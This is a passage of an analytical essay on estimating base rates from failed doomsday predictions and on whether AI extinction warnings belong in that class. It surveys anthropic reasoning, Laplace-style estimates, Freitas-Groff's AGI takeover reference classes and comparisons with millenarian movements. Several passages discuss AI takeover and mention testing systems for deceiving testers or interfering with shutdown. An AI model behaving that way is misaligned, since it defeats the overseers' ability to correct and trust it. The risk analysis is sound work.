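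This argument treats one's own existence as given. Nobody could have observed their own absence, so on this view nobody should be surprised to exist or draw any conclusion from it. In the example of the thousand worlds, some historians survive at either level of risk, and none of them should infer anything about that level from having survived.

### Survival as evidence

Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but says it is applied to the wrong question. The factor of 5.5 shows how few eruptions survivors will find if the chance of one is 50%. Survivors want to know how high the chance is, given the eruptions they have found. To work that out, they also have to take into account their own survival, which was more probable if eruptions are rare.

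Thomas shows that two effects cancel out, so a long record is a reliable guide to the true rate of dangerous events. Long survival is evidence that such events are rare, which lowers the estimate. But given that survival, the true rate is probably higher than the rate in the historical record, which raises the estimate.

He illustrates this with a man called Jacob, who flips a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. Each time it lands heads, there is a known chance that his dog will bark, but the dog stays quiet throughout. The silence is evidence that there were few heads. But Jacob has already counted the heads, so he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence and should trust his count. In this analogy, heads stand for eruptions and a bark stands for a fatal eruption.

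A defender of the anthropic shadow can object that Jacob might have heard a bark, whereas nobody can observe their own extinction. Similarly, someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes will catch only large fish, and so learns nothing about how many small ones are in the pond. Thomas replies that this depends on why the holes are that size. If somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be evidence that there are no small fish. Humanity's survival so far is likewise evidence about the risk, even though any observer is bound to find that humanity has survived.

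Thomas argues that being unable to observe one's own extinction makes no difference, using the example of Jill, a Martian whose life doesn't depend on what happens on Earth. Jill sees that Earth has had no fatal eruption and can obviously treat that as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same history. The only thing that might set his evidence apart from hers is that he knows he is Jack and not Jill. That has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should reach the same conclusion.

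Thomas makes assumptions too. He assumes that, given everything Jack and Jill both know, being Jack is as likely as being Jill whatever the rate of eruptions. He also assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, instead of starting from an imagined state in which they don't know who they are. He acknowledges that philosophers dispute this second assumption.

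Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses a game of Russian roulette to show what goes wrong if survival isn't treated as evidence. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and lives. If her survival were no evidence of which gun she was holding, she should be willing to switch guns for a small reward before the second round. But switching means using the dangerous gun in one of the two rounds, so her chance of surviving both would be about 1 in 1,000, compared with about one half if she kept the same gun.

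Crisford finds that the anthropic shadow does hold under two further assumptions. The first is that there are so many inhabited planets that some last a long time however common disasters are. The second is that observers must think of themselves as randomly drawn only from those at the same point in their planet's history. He considers the second arbitrary. It is unclear whether "the same point" would mean 4.5 billion years after the planet formed or 100,000 years after its inhabitants began to talk.

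Survival also counts as evidence under the two main theories of how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they had been drawn at random from all the observers in their universe. The self-indication assumption adds that a universe is more likely to be the real one if it has more observers. Jessica Taylor applies both to the Cold War in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*. She supposes that a cold war carries either a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction, with equal chances of each. The theories give different results at first, because the self-indication assumption lowers the chance of the high risk to 43.6% before anyone knows whether there was a cold war or how it ended. But for people who find themselves alive after a cold war, both theories give odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk.

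The critics have the better case. A historian who initially thought low and high risk equally likely can compare 990 with 107 and conclude that the chance of high risk is about 10%. Her world's survival is evidence of low risk, even though her list of ten failed predictions is worthless as a track record.

### How much survival is worth

Survival is evidence only about dangers that people actually faced. Miller's date carried no real chance of extinction, whereas every warning in the thousand worlds did.

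The evidence is strongest for natural hazards. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated in 2019 that *Homo sapiens* has been exposed to them for about 200,000 years. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the natural risk of extinction is 1 in 100 million a year than if it is 1 in 14,000. They worried that observer selection might distort such estimates and tested corrections for it, but Thomas argues that no correction is needed.

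New hazards have a much shorter record. If a hazard appeared eighty years ago, humanity would be only about twice as likely to have survived it so far with an annual extinction risk of 0.1% as with one of 1%. So even someone who rejects the anthropic shadow entirely can't get much reassurance from humanity's survival of a recent technology.

### Disasters that leave witnesses

A practical way to avoid the dispute is to count predictions of disasters that would leave plenty of people to record them, such as mass famines, world wars and the collapse of a single society. Some of these predictions have come true.

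In *Introduction to Borkheim*, written in December 1887, Engels predicted that Germany's next war would be a world war of unimagined violence. He expected eight to ten million soldiers to fight, the devastation of the Thirty Years' War to be compressed into three or four years, famine and disease to spread, and "crowns" to "roll into the gutters by the dozen". The newspaper *Der Sozialdemokrat* printed the forecast in January 1888, according to the notes to *Introduction to Sigismund Borkheim's Pamphlet*. In a letter that month, *Engels to Friedrich Adolph Sorge*, he raised the number of combatants to between ten and fifteen million.

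The war that began in 1914 lasted just over four years. It brought down the emperors of Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, along with about twenty lesser German rulers. Engels's numbers were too low, since the two sides mobilised more than sixty million men. He also called it "absolutely certain" that the war would exhaust everyone and create the conditions for the final victory of the working class. The exhaustion came without the victory, so a coder should score the prediction about the working class separately as a failure.

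Engels's success is less impressive because he set no deadline. An undated forecast of a great war can come true, but there is no date by which it has failed. But his details were much more likely to be wrong than the bare prediction of a war.

The French demographer Emmanuel Todd's forecast is a good example of a correct prediction that a society would collapse. In a book published in 1976, he argued from signs such as rising infant mortality that the Soviet system would break up within ten, twenty or thirty years. It broke up fifteen years later. The Ethiopian relief commission correctly warned of famine in March 1984, though its warning covered only the months ahead and was based on reports of hunger that had already begun.

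These hits belong in the same list as the failures.

| Prediction | Disaster | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels, 1887 | World war | None | Happened |
| Snow, 1960 | Some nuclear explosions, if the arms race went unchecked | End of 1970 | Failed, if the condition held |
| The Paddocks, 1967 | Famine in several poor countries, then much worse | 1975 | Partly right at first, then wrong |
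| Ehrlich, 1968 | Hundreds of millions starve | End of the 1970s, later the 1980s | Failed |
| Todd, 1976 | Collapse of the Soviet system | Within thirty years | Happened |
| Ethiopian relief commission, 1984 | Mass famine in Ethiopia | The coming months | Happened |

Three hits out of six is not a success rate, because these three were put in the table for being hits. But they mean that the sceptic can claim an unbroken record of failed predictions only for the end of humanity or civilisation. For human extinction, observer selection guarantees that record, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction.

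Most hazards vary in severity, so smaller disasters are also evidence about larger ones. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with the point that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who rebuild. If nuclear war were very likely and observer selection were keeping us from seeing the worst outcomes, most people should expect to find the remains of an earlier nuclear war.

To see how strong this evidence is, suppose that in the thousand worlds each warning has a 20% chance of being followed by a disaster, and that one disaster in ten kills everyone. After ten warnings, only about 13% of the surviving worlds would have had no disaster. If the chance of disaster were 0.1%, about 99% of them would have had none. A record with no disasters therefore favours the 0.1% risk over the 20% risk by more than seven to one, even for someone who doesn't count survival itself as evidence.

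Recorded history contains wars and plagues but nothing that killed most of humanity, which is some evidence against a high risk from hazards that usually leave survivors. Counting past disasters doesn't work for hazards that have no lesser, survivable form. Tegmark and Bostrom were partly concerned with one such hazard, vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy every planet it reached.

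### Warners who predicted visible events

Observer selection is mainly a problem for people who use failed predictions to argue that the world is hard to destroy. It matters much less when judging the forecasters, because most of them predicted something that people would have lived to see. If Harold Camping had been right about 21 May 2011, the people left behind would have had another five months to live. Charles Taze Russell expected governments to fall in 1914, Joshua Mhlakela expected Jesus to appear in 2025, and Deffeyes predicted a peak in oil production.

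Observer selection doesn't excuse a prophet who claimed certainty either. If extinction on a given date had been certain, no one would have survived it, so anyone alive the next day knows the prophet was wrong.

Even forecasts of extinction often include earlier stages that people can check. When Ehrlich said in 1969 that everyone would be gone within twenty years, he had already predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. Billions would have survived that famine and could have confirmed that prediction.

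## Calculating a base rate

Calculating a base rate from a record made up entirely of failures requires first deciding what counts as a case. The arithmetic is simple, but the result can range from 0.5% to 10% depending on those decisions.

### Deciding what to count

The first step is to define the predicted event. For a comparison with AI doom, it has to be human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and by that definition every past prediction failed. A looser definition, such as the end of the present world order, allows arguable hits. Charles Taze Russell expected human governments to fall in 1914, and a coder using that definition could count the four empires that the First World War brought down. The definition also needs a time limit. Hubinger's 10% estimate covers a decade, while the main question in the AI Impacts survey had no deadline, so no single rate is comparable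 with both.

The next step is to choose whether to count claims, claimants, movements or types of hazard. Harold Camping made four of the claims on Wikipedia's list, but he counts as one claimant and adds nothing to a list of hazards.

Which cases to include depends on the question. A count meant to assess the people who issued warnings should include every public prediction with a date, while one meant to assess the hazards themselves should include only things that could physically destroy the world.

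Finally, the compiler has to merge cases that stand or fall together, such as Miller's three dates in 1844.

### Rates from a row of zeros

Suppose each prediction in some class has a 1% chance of coming true. The chance that 50 independent ones all fail is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If each has only a 0.1% chance of coming true, the chance that all 50 fail is about 95%. A run of 50 failures is therefore unsurprising at either rate. It is good evidence against a rate of 20%, which would produce such a run about once in 70,000 tries, but it isn't enough to distinguish a small probability from zero.

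In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to get an estimate from such a record. He assumed that before any cases come in, every possible value of the true rate p is equally likely. After n cases with no hits, each value of p gets a weight of (1 − p)^n, which is the chance of seeing n misses if that value is correct. The weighted average of all the values is

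∫p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With s hits, the same method gives Laplace's rule:

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule has the same effect as adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record. Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of recorded sunrises and put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at about 1.8 million to one. The rule is meant for people who know nothing except the count. Critics ridiculed Laplace's figure, but he had added that anyone who understood what makes the sun rise should be far more confident.

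A common alternative, named after the British scientist Harold Jeffreys, adds half a hit and half a miss:

(s + 0.5)/(n + 1)

The calculation starts from a prior that puts more weight on rates close to 0 or 1, which seems more sensible for events that hardly ever or almost always happen.

Both formulas give a best guess. Medical researchers often want a limit instead, because a small trial of a new drug may produce no cases of a side effect that is fairly common. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases among n patients. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

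p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this the exact 95% upper bound. In one example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none has hearing loss, doctors can say with 90% confidence that the rate on the treatment is below 31%. This conclusion is weak because the sample is so small.

For samples above 30, the shortcut 3/n is close enough to the exact upper bound. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it, and adds that researchers who found no cases should ask how carefully they looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The bound is easy to misread as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug companies that use the shortcut to classify side effects can list an effect that never appeared in a trial as more frequent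 than it really is. The upper bound may be high because the drug is dangerous or only because the trial was small.

### How the unit changes the answer

The next table applies the three formulas to the same history, with no hits in any row. The figure of 200 claims is roughly the number on Wikipedia's list, and the other counts are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Unit | Cases | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% upper bound |
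|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate claims | 200 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 1.5% |
| Claimants | 150 | 0.7% | 0.33% | 2.0% |
| Movements or shared calculations | 40 | 2.4% | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| Types of hazard | 8 | 10% | 5.6% | 31% |

Correct arithmetic can give different base rates depending on what one counts. If one counts claims, even the upper bound is far below the 10% that Hubinger and others give for AI, but if one counts types of hazard, Laplace's rule gives exactly 10%.

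Separate claims are the easiest to count and need the least interpretation, but anyone can raise the count by making more predictions. If Camping had announced another hundred dates, Laplace's rule would have cut the estimate from 0.5% to 0.33%, even though a radio preacher's guesses don't change the actual risk.

Counting claimants solves that problem. It also suits a listener deciding whether to believe somebody new, because it measures how often people who say such things turn out to be right. But it still treats people who copied each other as independent cases. Paul Ehrlich and the two Paddocks would be three cases (four with Anne Ehrlich), although Paul Ehrlich took part of his argument from the Paddocks.

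Grouping people by movement or by calculation gives a count closer to the number of independent attempts to predict the end of the world, but it is hard to decide where one group ends and another begins. Charles Taze Russell applied Miller's method to a different verse, so he could count as a separate case or as a continuation of Miller's.

Types of hazard are the right kind of unit to count when estimating how hard the world is to destroy, because their number doesn't depend on how many predictions people made. A list of eight might contain nuclear war, natural pandemics, engineered germs, asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change, ozone loss and particle accelerators, which some people feared would create a black hole. Other people would choose a different list, and with so few cases each choice affects the estimate. Adding four more hazards would lower Laplace's estimate from 10% to 7%.

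The 10% also depends heavily on Laplace's starting point. With no cases at all, his rule gives 1/2, but hardly anyone expects half of all supposed threats to humanity to come true. Suppose someone starts instead at 1% and gives that opinion the weight of a single case, by adding 0.01 of a hit and 0.99 of a miss. After eight hazards without a hit, their estimate is 0.01/9, or 0.11%, about a ninetieth of Laplace's.

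More cases normally make such differences fade, but not when there are no hits. After 200 cases without a hit, the same person's estimate is 0.005% and Laplace's is 0.5%, still a factor of a hundred apart. A single hit in 200 would bring them to 0.5% and 1%. Any estimate from a record of zeros therefore depends heavily on the person's prior assumptions, however long the record is. The upper bound avoids this problem because it is not a best guess, which is a good reason to report both.

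### Cases that partly depend on each other

Merging is simple when one claim copies another outright, but many claims overlap only in part. People who run surveys have the same difficulty when they interview several members of one household. They estimate how many independent answers the interviews are worth with the formula

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of people in each household and ρ measures how alike their answers are, from 0 (no more than strangers') to 1 (identical).

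Suppose the 200 claims come from 40 movements with five claims each. If ρ, the correlation between claims from the same movement, is 0, they count as 200 cases, and if it is 1, they count as 40. At 0.5 they count as about 67, and Laplace's rule gives a base rate of roughly 1.5%. Survey researchers can estimate ρ from the variation in answers, but every prediction on this list failed, so the compiler has to judge how closely the claims are related from the reasoning behind them.

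### Counting years

Eight types of hazard is also a crude list because it gives each hazard equal weight. People have lived with supervolcanoes for about 200,000 years and with nuclear weapons for about 80. Counting years of exposure allows for that. If a hazard has gone n years without causing extinction, Laplace's assumption puts the chance that it does so within the next m years at

m/(n + m + 1)

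For the next decade, this method gives 11% for nuclear weapons (10/91) and 0.005% for supervolcanoes. It treats survival as ordinary evidence, as Teruji Thomas argues people should. The 11% is surely too high, since nuclear war is unlikely in any given decade and might well leave survivors, but it correctly reflects how little can be inferred from 80 years without other knowledge. The unit of time hardly affects the result. Counting the 80 years as eight decades gives 10%, and counting them as about 29,000 days gives 11%, because with smaller units the forecast also covers more of them. When the units are claims, splitting them does change the result, since each new AI warning still counts as one.

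The base rate of disasters that leave survivors is also naturally measured per year, and some of these disasters have happened. Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe* combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and found 17 events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in under a decade. Eleven have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Steinhardt also found that the frequency of these events is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed, so an event killing 10% should happen in about 0.2% of years.

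Steinhardt's 0.2% comes from the curve, because his list has no event of that size after 1500. The only two events that large are the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth. Two events in about two thousand years would be 0.1% a year, though records from the earlier centuries are poor. His longer list of 85 events needed merging, since he notes that the Taiping Rebellion appears in it as both a war and a famine. Many of the other events share causes, since bad harvests weakened people before epidemics and wars caused famines.

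Extending the curve to events that kill everyone overstates the risk from the old hazards of war, famine and disease. It gives such an event a chance of 0.02% a year, or 2% a century. If the risk had been that high throughout its history, humanity would have had about a 4 in a billion billion chance of lasting 200,000 years (0.9998^200,000). The curve for these hazards must therefore drop much more steeply somewhere between the deaths of a tenth of humanity and all of it, but we can't tell where from counts of smaller disasters.

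### A warning as testimony

Calculating any of these rates means treating a prediction as a trial that either comes true or doesn't. A listener can also treat the prediction as testimony, in which case how much it should change their mind depends on its likelihood ratio.

Take a reader who starts out giving some danger a 5% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 19.

| People warn if the danger is real | People warn if it is not | Likelihood ratio | The reader's 5% becomes |
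|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 10% | 9 | 32% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 5.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 5% |
| 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 2.6% |

Suppose the reader hears a warning, assumes that people seldom give one without cause, and raises their estimate to 32%. If they then learn about two thousand years of false alarms and decide that people warn almost as often when nothing is wrong, they should lower it to 5.6%. This large drop only reverses an increase they should not have made, though it may feel like a refutation of the danger. The false alarms give them no reason to go below 5%.

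A record of frequent false alarms can make a warning nearly useless, but it doesn't turn the warning into evidence of safety. If people warn in 95% of harmless cases, the likelihood ratio can't be above 1/0.95, or about 1.05, because they can't warn about more than 100% of real dangers.

That would require people to warn less often about real dangers than about imaginary ones, as in the last row of the table. This could happen if they worried about vivid dangers and overlooked serious ones. A more defensible way to get such a ratio is to ask whether a disaster will happen, rather than whether the danger is real, because a warning can lower the probability of a disaster by prompting people to prevent it, as the ozone warnings did. A critic who relied on this would have to admit that the warnings were useful.

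A list of failed predictions isn't enough to calculate even the false-alarm rate, because it leaves out the harmless developments that nobody warned about. If people predicted doom from 200 of 210 harmless developments, the rate is 95% and a warning is almost no evidence of danger. If they predicted it from 200 of 10,000, the rate is 2% and the likelihood ratio could be as high as 50. Nobody has counted the harmless developments that drew no warnings, and it is hard to say which ones a count should include.

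How much a warning should change the odds also depends on who gives it. Somebody will almost certainly predict disaster from any major new technology, so learning that somebody has done so is almost no evidence of danger. A warning from most of the people who work on a technology is stronger evidence, because it would be rarer if there were no danger. The likelihood ratios of several warnings can be multiplied only if the people giving them reached their views separately. Two independent warnings that each have a likelihood ratio of 3 have a combined ratio of 9, but if one person is repeating the other, the combined ratio is still 3.

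### Scoring a stated probability

Most of the old predictions were stated with certainty or near certainty, whereas recent warnings about AI usually come with a probability. One way to score both is by the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Another is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), where lower is better.

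| Forecast | Probability given to no event | Brier score if no event | Brier score if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

If the predicted event doesn't happen, the person who gave it a 10% chance does slightly worse than the sceptic who gave it 0.1%. The likelihood ratio between them is 0.90/0.999, or about 0.9, so someone who had found them equally credible should now favour the sceptic by about 53 to 47. If the event does happen, the person who said 10% had given it a hundred times the sceptic's probability, though nobody could compare the two forecasts if the event were human extinction.

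Al Gore's 75% chance of an ice-free North Pole falls in between. His score of 0.56 is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%, but one such miss doesn't prove that he was wrong to give a high probability. A single miss is enough to refute a forecast made with certainty, such as Camping's claim that the world would definitely end on 21 October 2011.

One failed forecast of 10% is thus very weak evidence, and a critic needs about thirty independent ones to make a strong case. The hundreds of AI researchers who gave 10% or more in the latest AI Impacts survey were all forecasting the same event, so if it doesn't happen, their answers will count as only one failed forecast.

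### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to calculate a base rate for AI from several reference classes at once. He entered the analysis in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. According to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023), the analysis won one of two second prizes of $37,500 out of 135 entries, but the judges don't endorse everything in the winning entries.

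Freitas-Groff was interested in superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than people at most mental work. He used five classes to estimate the chance that it would cause human extinction. These are his results for a period of fifty years:

| Reference class | Range of estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out when a more capable one arrived | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
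| Other threats to humanity, such as asteroids and germ warfare | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Accidents with existing AI systems | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

None of these classes consists of failed predictions. The class of earlier inventions comes closest. Freitas-Groff made it by picking, from a list of historic inventions, those for which he could imagine a story ending in something like extinction, whether or not anyone had told such a story at the time. The class therefore belongs to the record of the hazards.

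He then applied the Jeffreys formula, which for no hits is 1/(2n + 2). For extinction within ten years of an invention, he got about 0.5% when he counted each invention separately and 4.5% when he grouped them into categories. Those figures imply about 91 inventions in about 10 categories. He also calculated the rate that would leave only a 1% chance of seeing no extinctions, 1 − 0.01^(1/n), which was 4.9% per invention and 37% per category. The choice of unit therefore changed his results by a factor of between seven and nine. He thinks the Jeffreys results should perhaps serve as upper limits, because the formula starts from even odds and ignores humanity's long survival.

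The unit matters even more in his class of species. About half the species of large land animals died out after humans reached their part of the world, which gives a rate of 50% if humans are the only relevant case of a newly intelligent species. But there are eight species of great ape, and the other seven have apparently not wiped out any species, so the average for a great ape is 6.25%. The average across some 450 primate species is 0.11%. He kept all three figures. The extinctions took thousands of years, so to estimate a risk over decades he also assumed that an AGI might act much faster than a biological species, and gave this assumption half the weight.

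To combine the classes, he gave most weight to the one about species, then to the one about other threats to humanity, and much less to the rest. The arithmetic mean of the results is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.03%. They differ so much because the geometric mean, which he calculated from odds, gives tiny estimates much more influence. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric mean is about 0.1%. If the weights express how likely each class is to be the right one, the arithmetic mean is the correct choice, because the overall probability is then the weighted average of the estimates. Some of the geometric means are also distorted because he had to replace every zero with a positive number before he could calculate them. This is presumably why the geometric mean for existing AI systems is higher than the arithmetic mean, which can't happen when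 both use the same figures.

His overall range for extinction by 2070 is from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He concludes that the risk is too large to dismiss as far-fetched, but that most of the classes don't support a chance above one half. He calls the work rough and says he sometimes plays "a bit fast and loose" with the model. The weakest classes deserve even less weight than he gives them. The 58.5% for defective products is the share of car models that manufacturers recalled within fifty years, and a car recall has very little in common with human extinction. He admits that none of the curves he fitted to accidents with AI systems passed a statistical test.

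Freitas-Groff also estimated how much of humanity's present resources an AGI would come to control, using reference classes such as the share of land that humans have taken over and the share of assets that governments and companies own. His estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% and 26%. These are not probabilities of humans permanently losing control. He explained in the forum discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* that people could still decide what the AI did with the resources.

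One reader in that discussion asked about the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared, since they competed with us more directly than mammoths did. The author had looked into this and thought that perhaps one in about eighteen, the Neanderthals, had died out because of us, or about 6%. He left the figure out because the evidence was too unclear. Another reader worried that the analysis would give people a false sense of security. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* was meant only as a starting point, and the author said his own final probabilities were higher than the ones he had calculated.

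## Deciding whether AI extinction claims belong in the class

A base rate calculated from failed predictions applies to AI only if warnings about AI are the same kind of claim. Some critics compare people who fear AI to religious movements, and others to the scientists who warned of famine and nuclear winter. These comparisons depend on different similarities, so one can be wrong even if the other is right.

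### Comparisons with religious movements

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most detailed study of religious themes in writing about AI. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian expectations of the end: alienation from the world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so they can live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular science books on robotics and AI. For example, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to upload their minds into machines and leave their bodies behind.

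Ten years later, in *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci drew the base-rate conclusion himself, asking why anyone should believe the latest promises when no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He conceded that charts of technical progress are more promising evidence than a vision in the night, but objected that they leave out surprises and economic limits. His examples of progress were suggested email replies and robots that find their way around. He wrote four years before ChatGPT, so those examples no longer show how far the technology has to go, but his objection to extrapolation still needs an answer.

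A bigger problem for the critic is that Geraci was writing about promises. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, likewise describes a "techno-utopian dream" of escaping the body. People who think AI may kill everyone do not expect a purified body, so Geraci's elements fit the optimists much better than the people giving warnings.

In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the sociologist James Hughes (2008) finds millenarian expectations in religious movements and in secular ones, including revolutionary socialism. His secular examples include Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 called on the world to give up certain technologies, including robotics, because their products could copy themselves. Hughes warns of four biases: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalism, and the messianic belief that one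 person or group has a unique role in saving the world.

Hughes says he is not judging whether any prediction is accurate, and he calls the fear people felt during the Cuban missile crisis "entirely warranted". The biases he lists are a checklist for people examining their own reasoning. If an AI researcher believes that only his own small group can save humanity, that belief is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it is not much evidence about the danger.

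The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was less cautious. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he wrote that concern about AI risk has "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". To support this, he copied Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserted references to AI in brackets. The definition ends with a purified world in which the believers receive their reward.

AI extinction claims pass the test mostly because of Andreessen's insertions. He describes the transformed society as "AI utopia, dystopia, and/or end of the world", which covers almost any forecast of great change, and he describes the purified world as one with bans on AI. His own essay would pass the same test, since he expects AI to transform society, imagines it leading to "a material utopia", and calls developing it a moral obligation.

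In notes on the essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs objects that calling people a cult does not show whether AI will kill us all, though he sees no plausible way that it could. He also questions Andreessen's use of the Pessimists Archive, a collection of past panics about technology. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a new technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's list also leaves out correct predictions.

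### Comparisons with earlier technological fears

Ben Landau-Taylor's April 2026 Palladium essay, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, makes a stronger case for inclusion because it compares AI with other technologies. He dates the first popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation to the years after the First World War, when politicians and writers worried about new weapons. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attacks from the air. The war came seven years later, but it did not wipe out European civilisation. According to Landau-Taylor, it killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War.

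Landau-Taylor thinks most of these fears follow the same pattern. Intellectuals argue, usually soundly, that some process would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then describe vividly how this could happen within a decade or two, relying on weaker assumptions, which the careful ones state openly. Journalists, activists and novelists repeat the story without the assumptions. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, usually without anyone refuting the original argument.

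In every case, he says, people leap without justification from saying an apocalypse is possible to saying it will happen soon. One of his examples is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra on when "transformative AI" will arrive. Cotra called the path of development she assumed "relatively unrealistic", but used it because it was simpler to analyse. Another is the scenario *AI 2027*. A note added later explains that 2027 had been only the team's single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates ran from 2028 to 2032.

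This describes well how public alarm grows and fades. It is less useful for judging a technology, because people who go from thinking something is possible to thinking it will happen soon are sometimes right. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and the United States had an atomic bomb twelve years later. Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits.

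The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) emphasises the use of exponential growth and simulation. In *The Doom Franchise*, he argues that Paul Ehrlich's rough calculations about food gained an air of scientific rigour when *The Limits to Growth* presented a computer model. He hears the same reasoning from people who say that machine intelligence is growing exponentially and will kill us all if that growth continues. He thinks charts and numbers create an illusion of objectivity in both cases.

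Recht weakens his own comparison by calling scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts". His reason is that they compile what engineers and executives say they want to build, and those people have trillions of dollars to spend on it. If Recht is right, the trend in AI is more likely to continue than Ehrlich's was, because companies are paying to keep it going, whereas nobody was paying to produce a famine. That makes a forecast of very powerful AI more credible, although it doesn't show that such an AI would kill anyone.

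### Reasons to leave AI out

William Miller based his prediction that the earth would burn in 1844 on a verse in Daniel, and he had no physical process to explain how it would happen. People who warn about AI do describe a process. In the version that Palladium attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential of them, a sufficiently intelligent machine would by default exterminate humanity while pursuing its own goals, unless researchers matched those goals exactly to human ones on the first try. Andreessen calls this a "category error", because AI is not alive and wants nothing. But a machine doesn't have to be alive to act effectively towards a result that nobody intended, so his objection doesn't settle the matter. Ehrlich also had a mechanism, so having one doesn't distinguish the AI warnings from his predictions, only from Miller's.

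Another difference is that people who build AI are among those raising the alarm, though this has precedents. A TechCentral.ie columnist who groups AI with "grey goo" and "Frankenfoods" admits that alarms from a technology's builders are "a genuinely new development", but atomic scientists, programmers and the Shell geophysicist M. King Hubbert all warned about their own fields, with a mixed record.

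Warnings about AI also tend to be probabilistic or conditional. Hughes notes that Christians who expect Christ to return before the perfect age are generally fatalists who don't believe humans can change the date. But *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse* (Mascareño, 2024) finds that stories about both climate change and AI present catastrophe as inevitable yet avoidable if people act now. C. P. Snow's warning about nuclear weapons was also conditional, so conditions don't set AI apart from the secular cases. Landau-Taylor complains that careful forecasters who speak only of possible scenarios can never be proved wrong in public. That is true, but critics can't count those scenarios as failures either.

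Andreessen asks what would falsify the fear of AI, and how we would know that we were getting into a danger zone. These are fair questions, and researchers can begin to answer them by testing whether existing systems pursue goals that nobody gave them, deceive the people testing them, or interfere when someone tries to shut them down. The results, good or bad, should change a reader's estimate of the risk, though they would not prove that a much more capable system was safe or that it would cause extinction. Nobody could have tested Miller's reading of Daniel against observations of the world until the predicted day arrived.

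One reason to leave out the religious cases, according to Landau-Taylor, is that Christian millenarians expected a permanent utopia, not the destruction of society. In a later book, excerpted in ThePrint, Geraci likewise writes that in Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thinking the end of this world only prepares for a better one. The contrast is not complete, because Miller expected fire to consume everyone except the saved, and Yudkowsky expects a permanent utopia if researchers succeed in aligning AI.

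The contrast still matters because hope may explain many of the religious failures. Hughes cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who noticed that most predictions of uploading fall within the forecaster's own expected lifetime, a pattern that looks like wishful thinking. People who expect a machine to kill them and their children are presumably not predicting what they hope for, though they may have other biases, such as a wish to feel important.

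### Six features compared

The table below covers features that could plausibly be associated with a prediction's failure. "Peak oil" refers to the forecasts for world oil production, and "Y2K" refers to the prediction that modern society would collapse.

| Feature | Miller | C. P. Snow | Ehrlich | Peak oil | Y2K | AI doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed source | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
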